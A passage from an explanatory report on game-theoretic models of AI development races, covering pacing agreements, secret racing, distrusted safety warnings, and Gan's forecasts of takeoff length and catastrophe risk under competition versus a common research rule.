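1/(3 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 from pacing, and 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345 from racing.

Both developers would be 16 percent better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless of what happens. The probability of catastrophe is zero if both pace, but if both race it is 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59 percent, within the first time unit and approaches 100 percent if the race never ends. A forecast built on this model has to report both results because the parameters don't make either one more likely.

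In an example from the paper, whether the leader should pace depends on what it expects its rival to do. One developer is level with safety and leads the other by 0.1. It considers pacing until its rival draws level, which takes 0.2 time units. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has gained a short safe period and lost its lead. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that this is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. But if the rival paces once it has caught up, the same formula gives 0.370.

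The leader therefore risks little by slowing down. It loses about 0.005 if the rival keeps racing and gains about 0.025 if the rival also slows down, so slowing down is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will do the same. The follower has a reason to race in the meantime, because the further behind it is, the longer the leader would have to wait.

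Even when the pacing rule is an equilibrium, developers don't pace from every starting position. Two limits follow from the model's formulas at these values:

- A leader that is more than about 0.29 units of capability ahead prefers to race forever, even if its rival would pace after catching up. At that point it earns about 2.4 times as much as the follower, which is too much to give away.
- Two developers that are level with each other but more than about 0.06 units above the safety threshold also race on. Waiting for safety to catch up would take 0.12 time units, and they would be exposed to the hazard throughout.

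Under the second limit, developers that start on the threshold can no longer turn back after racing for only 0.12 time units. A forecaster who uses this model therefore needs to know where the developers stand today, as well as the hazard and the profits. The developers' position is hard to estimate because nobody has a scale for measuring safety against capability. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both developers know exactly where the threshold is, but real developers may disagree about whether they have already passed it.

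### Hidden models make pacing harder

In an extension of the model, developers can see only what their rival has deployed. A new internal AI system stays hidden for a fixed time *L*, during which it produces neither profit nor risk. Each developer paces until it sees something inconsistent with its rival pacing, and then races forever.

A developer that breaks the agreement gets a head start before it is caught. For judging whether the developer benefits, the head start begins when it first deploys a model it built in secret.

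For the next *L* time units, its deployed capability rises at speed 1 while its rival's rises at speed 0.5. Its profit therefore grows at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. It discounts the future at 3 and faces a hazard of 0.9, so each moment's profit counts for less than the last, at a rate of 3 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 2.4. This period is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4

After that, the rival races too. Profit now grows at 2 − 1 = 1, so the rate becomes 3 + 0.9 − 1 = 2.9. The rest of the race is worth 1/2.9 for each dollar of profit flow at that point, and the developer multiplies this by e^(−2.4*L*) to account for growth, delay and the chance of not surviving that long.

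Pacing is worth 0.4, so the agreement holds up to the lag at which

(1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9 = 0.4

Solving for the exponential gives e^(−2.4*L*) = 0.232, so *L* = 1.461/2.4, or about 0.61 time units. With a longer lag, secret racing is profitable and the agreement collapses. At a lag of 0.61, a developer that cheats builds a lead of about 0.3 units of capability, which makes its later profits 36 percent higher than in an even race.

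Repeating the calculation for other hazards gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

| Hazard | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lag, in time units | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.61 | No limit |

If the danger is only just large enough to justify pacing, even a short period of secrecy makes the agreement fail. Secrecy doesn't matter when the danger is very large, because a developer wouldn't want to race even if nobody ever found out. Developers who are tied could still both race, however quickly racing is detected and however large the danger, so openness can make pacing possible but can't ensure it.

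How long 0.61 time units lasts depends on the calibration. The discount rate in the model is 3 per time unit. If a developer discounts future profits at 30 percent a year, one time unit is ten years, so the limit is about six years and the hazard is 9 percent a year. If one time unit is a year, the limit is about seven months, but the developer has to discount at 300 percent a year, which no ordinary company does.

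A forecaster also cannot simply choose a lower discount rate, because the model requires it to exceed *α* − *β*, the rate at which profits grow when both developers race. Otherwise, an endless race without a catastrophe would be infinitely valuable. An industry whose profits double every year would need a discount rate above 69 percent. The model is therefore more useful for showing which changes help pacing than for setting a maximum number of months.

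The assumption that hidden models have no effect is also doubtful. Developers use internal models for research, so a secret lead could grow faster than in the calculation, which would make cheating more tempting. Internal models can also cause accidents before release, which would make cheating less tempting.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers commit to revealing internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. That would shorten the lag without forcing them to release models early.

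However, a result in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could make things worse. In that model, a developer that stops can never restart, and the hazard disappears once both have stopped. Each developer learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In the paper's main example, the race can continue forever if the average delay is longer than 15 time units.

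The trouble arises when each developer also suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Suppose each believes there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. (The hazard in the example is so high that even this slim hope can be worth acting on.) The effect of faster news then depends on the average delay:

- **Above about 2.3 time units**, the developers can agree to stop on the same date. Neither wants to keep racing just to check on the other, because the check takes too long.
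- **Between about 2.3 and 0.56**, checking is cheap enough that each prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop. Neither stops, and the race ends in catastrophe.
- **Below about 0.56**, a developer can afford to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, but Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that greater danger deters nobody in a race to deploy AGI.

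Tan's model has two states. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the first to deploy gets its value *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each state *D*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

first to deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

other state: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The same catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

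In an invented example, the cost is 10, the chance of safety is 80 percent, and a catastrophe would cause each state a loss of 100. Each state wants to be first once *V* exceeds 10/0.8 = 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds (10 + 20)/0.8 = 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If *V* is 30, the state that deploys first expects −6 and the other expects −20, so both try to deploy first even though they expect a loss from doing so.

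| *V* = 30 | First to deploy | Other state | Advantage of being first | Suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe costs 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 | 12.5 to 37.5 |
| Catastrophe costs 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 14 | 12.5 to 262.5 |

If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the advantage of being first is still 14. The only change is that states deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of values.

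Tan proposes two ways to close the region. One is to require collateral from the first state to deploy, which it would forfeit if its system were unsafe. The collateral would have to be twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay if the catastrophe were global ruin. The other is to guarantee the loser a share of the winnings. In the example where the catastrophe is a loss of 100, a 40 percent share would delay deployment until *V* reached 62.5, the point at which the two states together expect to gain.

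### Why the two models disagree

The winner-takes-all prize doesn't explain the disagreement. If the loser gets a share *S* of the winnings, the value at which a state wants to deploy rises to *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which still doesn't depend on how damaging a catastrophe would be.

The two models also measure the loss from a catastrophe differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer loses only its future profits, while in Tan's the loss can be any size. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if developers also cared about the harm to society, so this difference does not explain why the two models reach different results.

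In Tan's comparison, a developer doesn't face less danger if it delays. The chance of safety rises with the time spent on research, but Tan compares the first state to deploy with the other state at the same date. If one state holds back, its rival deploys at once, with the same chance of catastrophe.

Suppose instead that when one state holds back, there is a probability *ρ* that the other does too, in which case nobody deploys and both get 0. Holding back now carries less risk, and the catastrophe term no longer cancels. A state prefers to deploy only if

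*πV* − *I* > *ρ*(1 − *π*)*D*

With *V* at 30 and a catastrophe cost of 100, this becomes 14 > 20*ρ*, so a state holds back if it is more than 70 percent sure that its rival will. If the catastrophe cost is 1,000, it needs to be only 7 percent sure. With this one assumption changed, a larger catastrophe makes a state more willing to hold back. In Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons, a more destructive war similarly raises the threshold for a first strike when waiting means survival.

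The same test also works in the other direction. Suppose two developers are level in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and one of them races whatever happens. If the other slows down, the frontier still moves at full speed and the hazard stays the same. Slowing down only lowers its own profit, so it should race however high the hazard is, as in Tan's model.

One developer's delay can therefore lower the danger in two ways. If the leader delays, the danger falls because only the leader's capability creates it, but this lasts only until the rival catches up. If a developer that is level with its rival or behind it delays, the danger falls only if the rival slows down in response. Tan rules out both by assuming that, once a race is under way, the rival speeds up by default.

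This also changes the interpretation of the suicide region. Deployment there has a negative expected value, so the choice between deploying and waiting is an assurance game. Tan's result describes the equilibrium in which each state expects the other to deploy.

Tan's discussion of monitoring fits this reading. If a leader could verify that its rival was years from being able to deploy, it could stop worrying about being second and weigh the costs and benefits normally. Near the end of the race, though, Tan expects verification to backfire, because a lagging developer that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

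A forecaster can choose between the models by estimating how much the total danger would fall if the leading developer postponed a release by six months. If a rival with equally risky technology is a month behind and determined to release it, the delay would reduce the danger very little, and Tan's model is the better guide. If the nearest rival is a year behind, or would probably use the time for its own safety work, the delay would reduce it more, and Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better.

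The models also make different predictions about a serious but survivable accident. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers that raise their estimate of the hazard become more inclined to pace. In Tan's, they carry on as before unless the accident leads governments to change the payoffs. They may even speed up if each thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a state believes its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, going first has an extra benefit of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and that benefit grows if the state comes to see a catastrophe as worse.

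### Warnings that rivals distrust

A developer may find evidence of a danger before it causes an accident and tell the others. But its competitors have reason to suspect a trick when they hear "this is too dangerous, we should all slow down."

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two developers, each with its own private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Both can get stuck refusing to act unless the risk is extremely high, because acting sooner could lose them their place in the race. They then fail to act together even when the warnings are compelling. A developer that discloses only its most alarming evidence can make this worse by undermining trust in everything it shares.

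A calculation with illustrative numbers, not taken from the model, shows how much distrust matters. Suppose a rival thinks a danger is 20 percent likely to be real. It expects a developer to always warn of a real danger, but also to give a false warning half the time when the danger isn't real, to slow the rival down. A warning then raises the rival's estimate only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33 percent. If the rival expects false warnings only 5 percent of the time, its estimate rises to 83 percent.

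In the model, the remedy is for rivals to be nearly able to verify the evidence themselves. This limits a developer's ability to warn a rival that is far behind about a danger that only the most advanced systems show, because that rival can't check the claim.

Even a warning that everyone believes can speed up a race. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) points out that proof of a dangerous capability also suggests that the developer has made progress. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders, but competitors also learned from it that such a model existed. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that public records can't be used to determine whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

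In Ding's model, a verified warning makes a rival more cautious about the danger but also more worried about falling behind, and the worry can outweigh the caution. In the numerical example, 70 percent of developers that find a danger have also reached an important technical milestone, and a rival wants to accelerate if it thinks the chance that the developer giving the warning has reached it is above 60 percent. But if the rival accelerated after every warning, too many advanced developers would keep quiet to protect their lead, and a warning would be weaker evidence of progress. In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after about 61 percent of warnings.

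Rewarding developers for reporting dangers can then make accidents more likely. When Ding raises the reward in the example from 3.25 to 6.25, more developers issue warnings, but the rival now accelerates after every warning. Public warnings, which slightly reduced the chance of an accident at the lower reward, now increase it. Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because a developer issues one only if it expects the protection to outweigh the danger from a faster rival.

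Ding finds that a confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem is a better remedy. With this channel, at the lower reward, the share of public warnings that lead the rival to accelerate falls from 61 to 8 percent, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. This result is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness. In their model, developers that are already pacing reveal progress so that neither can secretly break away. Ding's model has no pacing agreement to protect, so a rival that hears of progress learns only that it needs to catch up.

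## Turning a one-developer takeoff forecast into a race

The models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Tan can show whether developers restrain or provoke each other, but neither gives a date. A forecaster who already has a date for one developer can keep that forecast and replace only the assumption that sets the developer's behaviour. Gan does this for the takeoff period. He starts with a single-developer scenario, lets several developers each choose a research share, and calculates how many months they take and how likely a catastrophe becomes.

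### The forecast for one developer

Gan took the outline from the example of a government risk cap that AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The outline doesn't specify how fast compute grows or how a developer divides it, so Gan had to add both. His companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), lists the borrowed judgments separately from the added parameters.

| Input | Value | Source |
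|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Catastrophe probability at full speed | 75 percent | AI Futures Project |
| Catastrophe probability if the government caps risk | 40 percent | AI Futures Project |
| Number of developers | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan |
| Use of compute at full speed | 50 percent research, 5 percent safety, 45 percent customers | Gan |
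| Help from AI in research | Research at the end is 10 times as fast for the same compute | Gan |

The pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. More capable models also speed up the work that produces their successors. At full speed, a developer takes about 15 months to get halfway from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, then 3 months to cover the rest.

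To find how long the takeoff period lasts at a different research share, note that a developer has to do the same amount of research whatever share it chooses, once we allow for AI's help. Compute doubles every 6 months, so its square root doubles every 12. With a constant research share *x*, the research done by month *T* is therefore proportional to √*x* × (2^(*T*/12) − 1). Setting this equal to the amount done in 18 months at a share of 0.5 gives

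2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If the developer halves its research share to 0.25, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.59, and *T* is 22.1 months. If progress were proportional to research compute and compute didn't grow, halving the share would double the takeoff period to 36 months. Diminishing returns alone would reduce this to 25.5 months. Growing compute reduces it further to 22.1, because a slower developer does more of its research in later months, when it has more compute.

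### How much danger a month of delay removes

Slowing down has two opposite effects on risk. Safety research gets more time before each new model arrives, but the developer also spends more months operating the models it already has. In Gan's model, half of the hazard at full speed comes from operating models and half from training stronger ones, and safety knowledge reduces both.

The 40 percent figure determines the strength of that protection. Gan treats the risk cap as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which compute stops growing but safety research continues. The 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A year of safety research cuts this to 0.493, the wait itself adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 gives a probability of 40 percent. A year of safety research at the usual share therefore removes about 64 percent of all later hazard.

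This conversion is a large assumption. AI Futures Project was describing assessors who cap each developer's risk month by month. It prefers such caps partly because they would slow development late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest, but the pause in Gan's calibration comes at the beginning. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

Gan then calculates the value of a month, which is how much cumulative hazard one more month of delay would remove. He states it in percent, where 1 percent means 0.01 of cumulative hazard. At a research share of 50 percent, the extra safety knowledge removes about 10.8 percent and the extra exposure adds about 2.6 percent, so the month is worth a little over 8 percent.

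Gan's results, with some of the months filled in from the arrival formula, show how this value changes as a developer slows down:

| Research share, percent | Takeoff period, months | Catastrophe probability, percent | Hazard removed by one more month, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15.8 | 79 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 18 | 75 | 8.3 |
| 25 | 22.1 | 66 | 6.8 |
| 11 | 27.7 | 53 | 5.0 |
| 3.1 | 37 | 33 | 2.8 |
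| 0.33 | 55 | 12 | 0.75 |
| 0.06 | 69 | 6 | 0.25 |

The early months of delay reduce the danger most. Once a developer has slowed to a takeoff period of several years, safety knowledge has removed most of the danger, and another month adds little. The table describes only the technology, so to predict which row developers will choose, a forecaster also has to know how much they lose by delaying another month.

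### Adding rivals

Suppose three developers have identical technology and compute. Each chooses one research share at the start and keeps it.

A catastrophe at any developer destroys the payoffs of all three. Each developer accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, so if one delays and makes its own development safer, the total falls by only a third as much as it would if all three did so. For example, a delay that would remove 9 percent of cumulative hazard if all three developers took part removes 3 percent if only one does.

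Each developer that survives keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3*B* for commercial leadership. The industry is worth 6*B* in total, and the prize is half of that. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, since customers can switch to a later model. Gan uses a logistic contest like Emery-Xu and colleagues', with the lead measured in months. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

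Now let one of three level developers consider another month of delay:

1. Its chance of winning falls by about 1.67 percentage points. With a prize of 3*B*, this costs it 0.05*B*.
2. It was expecting its own business plus a one-third chance of the prize, or 2*B* in all if nothing went wrong. The loss is therefore 2.5 percent of its expected payoff.
3. It also receives everything a month later. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, this costs another 0.25 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent.
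4. In return, the industry's cumulative hazard falls by one third of the value of a month. The delay is worthwhile only if that value is at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percent.

Gan calls this minimum the hurdle. For any number of developers it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* (kappa) is the strength of the contest, and *π* is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 7.5 percent a month and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

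Under a common rule, the industry sets one research share for everybody. All three developers arrive together, so a delay doesn't affect anyone's chance of winning, and the full reduction in hazard counts as a benefit. The only drawback of a month's delay is the discount rate, so the hurdle is 0.25 percent, a thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The forecast is in the table row whose last column matches the hurdle. Racing developers stop slowing down when another month would reduce the risk by 8.3 percent, which is where research gets 50 percent of compute. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they keep slowing down until another month would reduce the risk by only 0.25 percent. Research then gets 0.06 percent of compute, the takeoff lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 6 percent.

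Gan's racing forecast is identical to the single-developer forecast he started with because he chose *κ* to make them match. He assumed that "full speed" in the original scenario already describes developers who are racing. If so, a forecaster who shortened the 18 months "because of the race" would be counting competition twice. The conversion becomes useful when something changes, such as the number of developers, because the research share can now change with it.

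The 69-month figure calls for more caution because it assumes that compute keeps doubling every 6 months for almost six years, a 2,900-fold increase, while developers spend almost none of it on better models. Investors might not pay for compute used this way. The rule also keeps the share constant throughout. AI Futures Project points out that this adds most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. A rule that tightened towards the end could plausibly achieve the same safety with less delay.

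Foreign competition would also become a factor long before month 69. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the best common share is 7.7 percent, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the catastrophe probability is 47 percent. For an American rule that China does not match, this result is a more sensible comparison than the 6 percent.

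The common rule is also best only for the developers themselves. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

### Changing the number of developers

If the prize, the value of each business and *κ* stay fixed, the hurdle rises as more developers enter, because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from and accounts for a smaller part of the shared hazard.

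| Developers | Hurdle, percent | Research share, percent | Takeoff period, months | Catastrophe probability, percent | Forecast with research share fixed at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 | 18 months, 75 percent |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50 | 18.0 | 75 | 18 months, 75 percent |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 | 18 months, 75 percent |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 | 18 months, 75 percent |

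A forecaster who fixes the research share will forecast 18 months however many developers there are. If two of the three merged, that forecast would be almost ten months too short and its risk estimate 22 points too high. The error is smaller when a fourth developer enters, because there is less room to speed up. With four developers, the hurdle is higher than the value of a month at any research share, so they raise the share to 95 percent, the most the model allows because it reserves 5 percent for safety.

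That leaves no compute for customers, which is hard to believe for companies competing for commercial leadership. Payoffs in the game depend only on what developers have at the end of the takeoff period, so a developer loses nothing by turning customers away before then. Another of Gan's papers, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), reports Anthropic's statement that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. A developer in that position gives up revenue whenever it moves chips into research, and it may need that revenue to buy more chips. Including this cost would probably lower the four-developer share to well below 95 percent.

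The size of the entry effect also depends on how a newcomer changes the physical danger. The table assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same for any number of developers, so each developer becomes less dangerous when another enters. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the change in incentives. It would suit a project that splits into two, each with half the risk. For a new company that builds its own powerful models, it makes more sense to keep the hazard per developer fixed and let the total grow.

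Gan also tries that, and his formula then gives hurdles of about 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 percent for two, three, four and five developers. A fourth developer now makes the others slightly slower, because the prize makes up less of what each can expect while each still accounts for the same amount of hazard. In Gan's calculations, which cover one to five developers, total risk still rises with each added developer.

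This reverses the error made by a forecaster who holds the research share fixed. With constant hazard per developer and a fixed share of 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would be 84 percent with four developers and 90 percent with five. These figures are too high, because the developers would respond to the entry by spending less on research. Under the other assumption, the fixed-share forecast of 75 percent was too low. How to adjust a forecast for a new entrant therefore depends on whether the entrant adds new danger or divides the existing danger among more developers.

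New developers can also enter without adding to the industry's total resources, for instance when developers bid for the same limited supply of chips. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fits this case better than Gan's, in which each new developer brings its own compute. In this model, having more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make the outcome safer below the critical size and makes it more dangerous above it.

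A restriction on compute could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists behind the model, favours both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain (University of Chicago Harris School, 2026). Gan's game can't test this advice because it fixes the safety share at 5 percent, so extra compute can't lead a developer to choose a larger share.

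Adding competitors doesn't increase recklessness in every model. Polborn (2025) describes a race in which all players end up at the same level of activity, even if they value winning differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and additional ones reduce the recklessness, which Polborn contrasts with other problems in which people harm each other. The rise in Gan's table between two and four developers therefore depends on his payoffs, and a forecaster should check that the prize, the contest and the hazard fit the industry before relying on it.

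### How much of the risk comes from the contest

Racing developers move faster than they would under the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the hazard it creates. Economists call the other two thirds, which falls on others, an externality. Knowing which factor matters more would help in choosing a policy, since sharing out the prize addresses the competition, while making developers liable for the harm they cause addresses the externality.

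Gan removes each in turn:

| | Developers compete for the prize | Speed doesn't affect who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Each counts a third of its own hazard | Hurdle 8.25 percent; risk 75 percent | Hurdle 0.75 percent; risk 12 percent |
| Each counts all of its own hazard | Hurdle 2.75 percent; risk 33 percent | Hurdle 0.25 percent; risk 6 percent |

Risk is 75 percent under racing and 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. If we remove the contest first, risk falls to 12 percent, which closes 63 points, or 91 percent of the gap. If we first make developers count all of their own hazard, risk falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, and that second step closes only 39 percent of the gap.

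The answers differ so much because the two forces multiply each other. The contest adds 2.5 percentage points to the hurdle for a developer that counts all of its own hazard, but 7.5 points for one that counts only a third. There is therefore no single answer to how much of the risk comes from the contest.

Gan averages the two orders and gets 65 percent. The average is a reasonable summary if a single number is needed, but it doesn't describe either policy. A government that only removes the contest should expect the 63-point reduction, but if it has already made developers fully answerable for their own hazard, removing the contest would reduce the risk by a further 27 points. Anyone who quotes "91 percent of the risk is due to competition" should also say whether the externality remains.

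### Where the strength of the contest comes from

Gan assumed that racing developers spend 50 percent of their compute on research, calculated that another month is worth 8.3 percent at that share, and chose *κ* so that the hurdle would also be 8.3 percent. He didn't measure *κ* from developers' behaviour or from the market. Discounting and the externality account for 0.75 points of the hurdle, so the contest must account for the other 7.5. Gan's method therefore counts the whole remainder as part of *κ*, the contest term, even if some of it has another cause, such as executives pushing for speed because they enjoy being first or expect to cure diseases.

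For the same reason, the 18-month result isn't evidence that the model is right. Gan's finding that the contest accounts for 94 percent of the difference between the two hurdles isn't evidence either, because that figure follows from the assumed racing share, the number of developers and the discount rate.

The forecasts for other situations depend heavily on the fitted contest strength. At half that strength, three developers would spend 8 percent on research and take 29.4 months, with a risk of 49 percent, which is a bigger change than removing one developer would cause. At twice that strength, they would race at the 95 percent limit. The fit also determines only the product of *κ* and the prize share *π*, so it doesn't separate a large prize that depends weakly on speed from a small prize that depends strongly on it, since both give the same racing share.

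A *κ* of 0.075 implies that a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds of commercial leadership by 2.5. One way to test the fit would be to compare that figure with the effect of past head starts in search engines, smartphones or earlier AI models, although each offers only a few cases.

### The same race at 25 percent risk

The 75 percent probability is also a judgment, and Gan repeats the exercise with 25 percent. He takes the lower figure from Samotsvety Forecasting, a group that in 2022 estimated a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. He also lowers the probability under the risk cap from 40 to 10 percent, which keeps the proportional cut in cumulative hazard the same.

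| | 75 percent risk at full speed | 25 percent risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdle for racing developers, percent | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Research share under a common rule, percent | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Takeoff period under a common rule, months | 69 | 48 |
| Catastrophe probability under a common rule, percent | 6 | 4 |
| Part of the risk gap due to the contest, removed first | 91 percent | 69 percent |
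| Part due to the contest, removed second | 39 percent | 20 percent |
| Average of the two orders | 65 percent | 44 percent |

Racing developers still take 18 months, because Gan refits *κ* to keep their research share at 50 percent. A common rule still slows them to about 48 months, according to the arrival formula. But the contest now accounts for less than half of the risk gap on average.

Refitting *κ* also changes what it implies about the contest between developers. When the danger is lower, a month of delay removes less hazard, so a much weaker contest can explain why developers don't slow down. Gan's equation puts *κ* just under 1 percent a month, which means a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize by only about 1.12. Both calibrations reproduce the same racing speed, but they imply very different markets. Against a single rival, a year's lead gives a developer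 about a 71 percent chance of winning under the first calibration and about 53 percent under the second. Evidence about the value of a lead could therefore help to decide between them.

### Calibrations that have no solution

For some combinations of inputs, no contest strength produces a race at 50 percent research. Gan finds two ways this can happen, with opposite implications.

The calibration fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because the same 75 percent risk is then packed into fewer months and each month of exposure is more dangerous. With a 9-month takeoff period, exposure adds 6.4 percent per month of delay instead of 2.6, and the value of a month is highest at a research share of 16 percent. Above that share, going faster makes further acceleration more attractive, because the developer gets out of danger sooner. A developer whose rivals chose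 50 percent would do best either by slowing almost to zero or by racing to the limit. If *κ* stays at 0.075, all three developers race to the limit and finish in 7 months. This problem affects forecasts that people actually hold, since AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the takeoff period start at 9 months. With a 36-month takeoff period, the calibration works, and the common rule gives 84 months and a 4 percent risk.

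The calibration also fails if the catastrophe probability at full speed is below about 12 percent. At 10 percent, another month of delay removes only 0.63 percent of hazard at the assumed racing share, less than the 0.75 percent that discounting and the externality already require, so developers would spend more than half their compute on research even without a prize. In surveys of AI researchers, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome is between 5 and 10 percent. Gan rightly notes that his figure should be higher than such estimates, since it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. Still, many researchers' views may be close to the level at which the model can explain the race without a contest.

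Developers' beliefs about the danger matter even more. Gan uses a single number for both the actual danger and the danger developers consider when choosing a speed. Suppose the actual risk is 75 percent but the people in charge believe it is 10 percent. They would then race hard for reasons that have little to do with the prize, and a policy that removed the contest would not lower the risk to 12 percent. Better evidence of danger might slow them more. A forecaster who adapts the model should enter the two numbers separately, using developers' beliefs to find the research share and the forecaster's own estimate of the hazard to find the risk.

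## Forecasting the effect of a safety rule or of one developer slowing down

A forecaster can estimate a policy's effect by running the race model twice. In the first run, the forecaster changes only what the policy changes directly and keeps every developer's behaviour as it was. In the second, the developers can choose again. The first run gives the same result as a single-actor forecast, and the difference between the two results is the effect of strategic responses.

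Most of the examples below start from Gan's race between three developers. They spend 50 percent of their compute on research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

### Safety gains that developers spend on speed

If a new method made safety research 25 percent more productive and developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But Gan finds that developers would raise their research share to 61 percent, which would shorten the takeoff period to about 17 months, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

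They speed up because the new method changes how much a month of delay reduces the hazard, while their hurdle stays at 8.3 percent. Each month of safety research now removes a larger fraction of the hazard ahead, but there is less hazard to remove. At a research share of 50 percent, the second effect is slightly larger, so the last month of delay is no longer worthwhile.

A rule that makes every developer spend more compute on safety has a similar effect. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share from 5 to 25 percent therefore makes learning 0.5 + 0.5 × √5 = 1.62 times as fast. Gan's formulas give a risk of about 46 percent if research stays fixed at 50 percent, and 53.6 percent once developers respond.

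| Change | Risk with speed fixed, percent | Risk after responses, percent | New research share, percent | New takeoff period, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 75 | 50 | 18 |
| Safety research 25 percent more productive | 63 | 66 | 61 | 16.9 |
| Safety research 50 percent more productive | 51 | 59 | 78 | 15.6 |
| Safety research twice as productive | 32 | 44 | 95 (limit) | 14.6 |
| 10 percent of compute on safety | 65 | 68 | 59 | 17.1 |
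| 25 percent of compute on safety | 46 | 54 | 75 (limit) | 15.8 |

In every row, the developers' responses cancel between a quarter and a third of the gain. The safety measures still help a lot, but a forecaster who ignores these responses would overstate the benefit and put the end of the takeoff period up to three months too late.

In this model, developers' responses can also add to the direct effect. When safety research is 25 percent less productive than expected, the risk would be 86 percent if developers kept their speed fixed. But delay then removes too little hazard to be worthwhile to them at any speed, so they speed up to the 95 percent limit and the risk reaches 89 percent.

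The two rows at the limit leave no compute for customers, which is as implausible here as it was for four developers. Gan's payoffs don't include revenue from customers, so a developer free to choose its safety share would move its customer compute into safety. Gan fixes the share for this reason. The model can estimate what happens if a rule sets the share at 25 percent, but not how much compute developers would devote to safety without the rule.

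### When safer technology makes a disaster more likely

In Gan's model, developers adjust their speed gradually, so speeding up cancels only part of each safety gain. If they instead had to choose between a powerful version of a technology and a safer, weaker one, a small safety improvement could lead them to choose the powerful version and leave everyone worse off.

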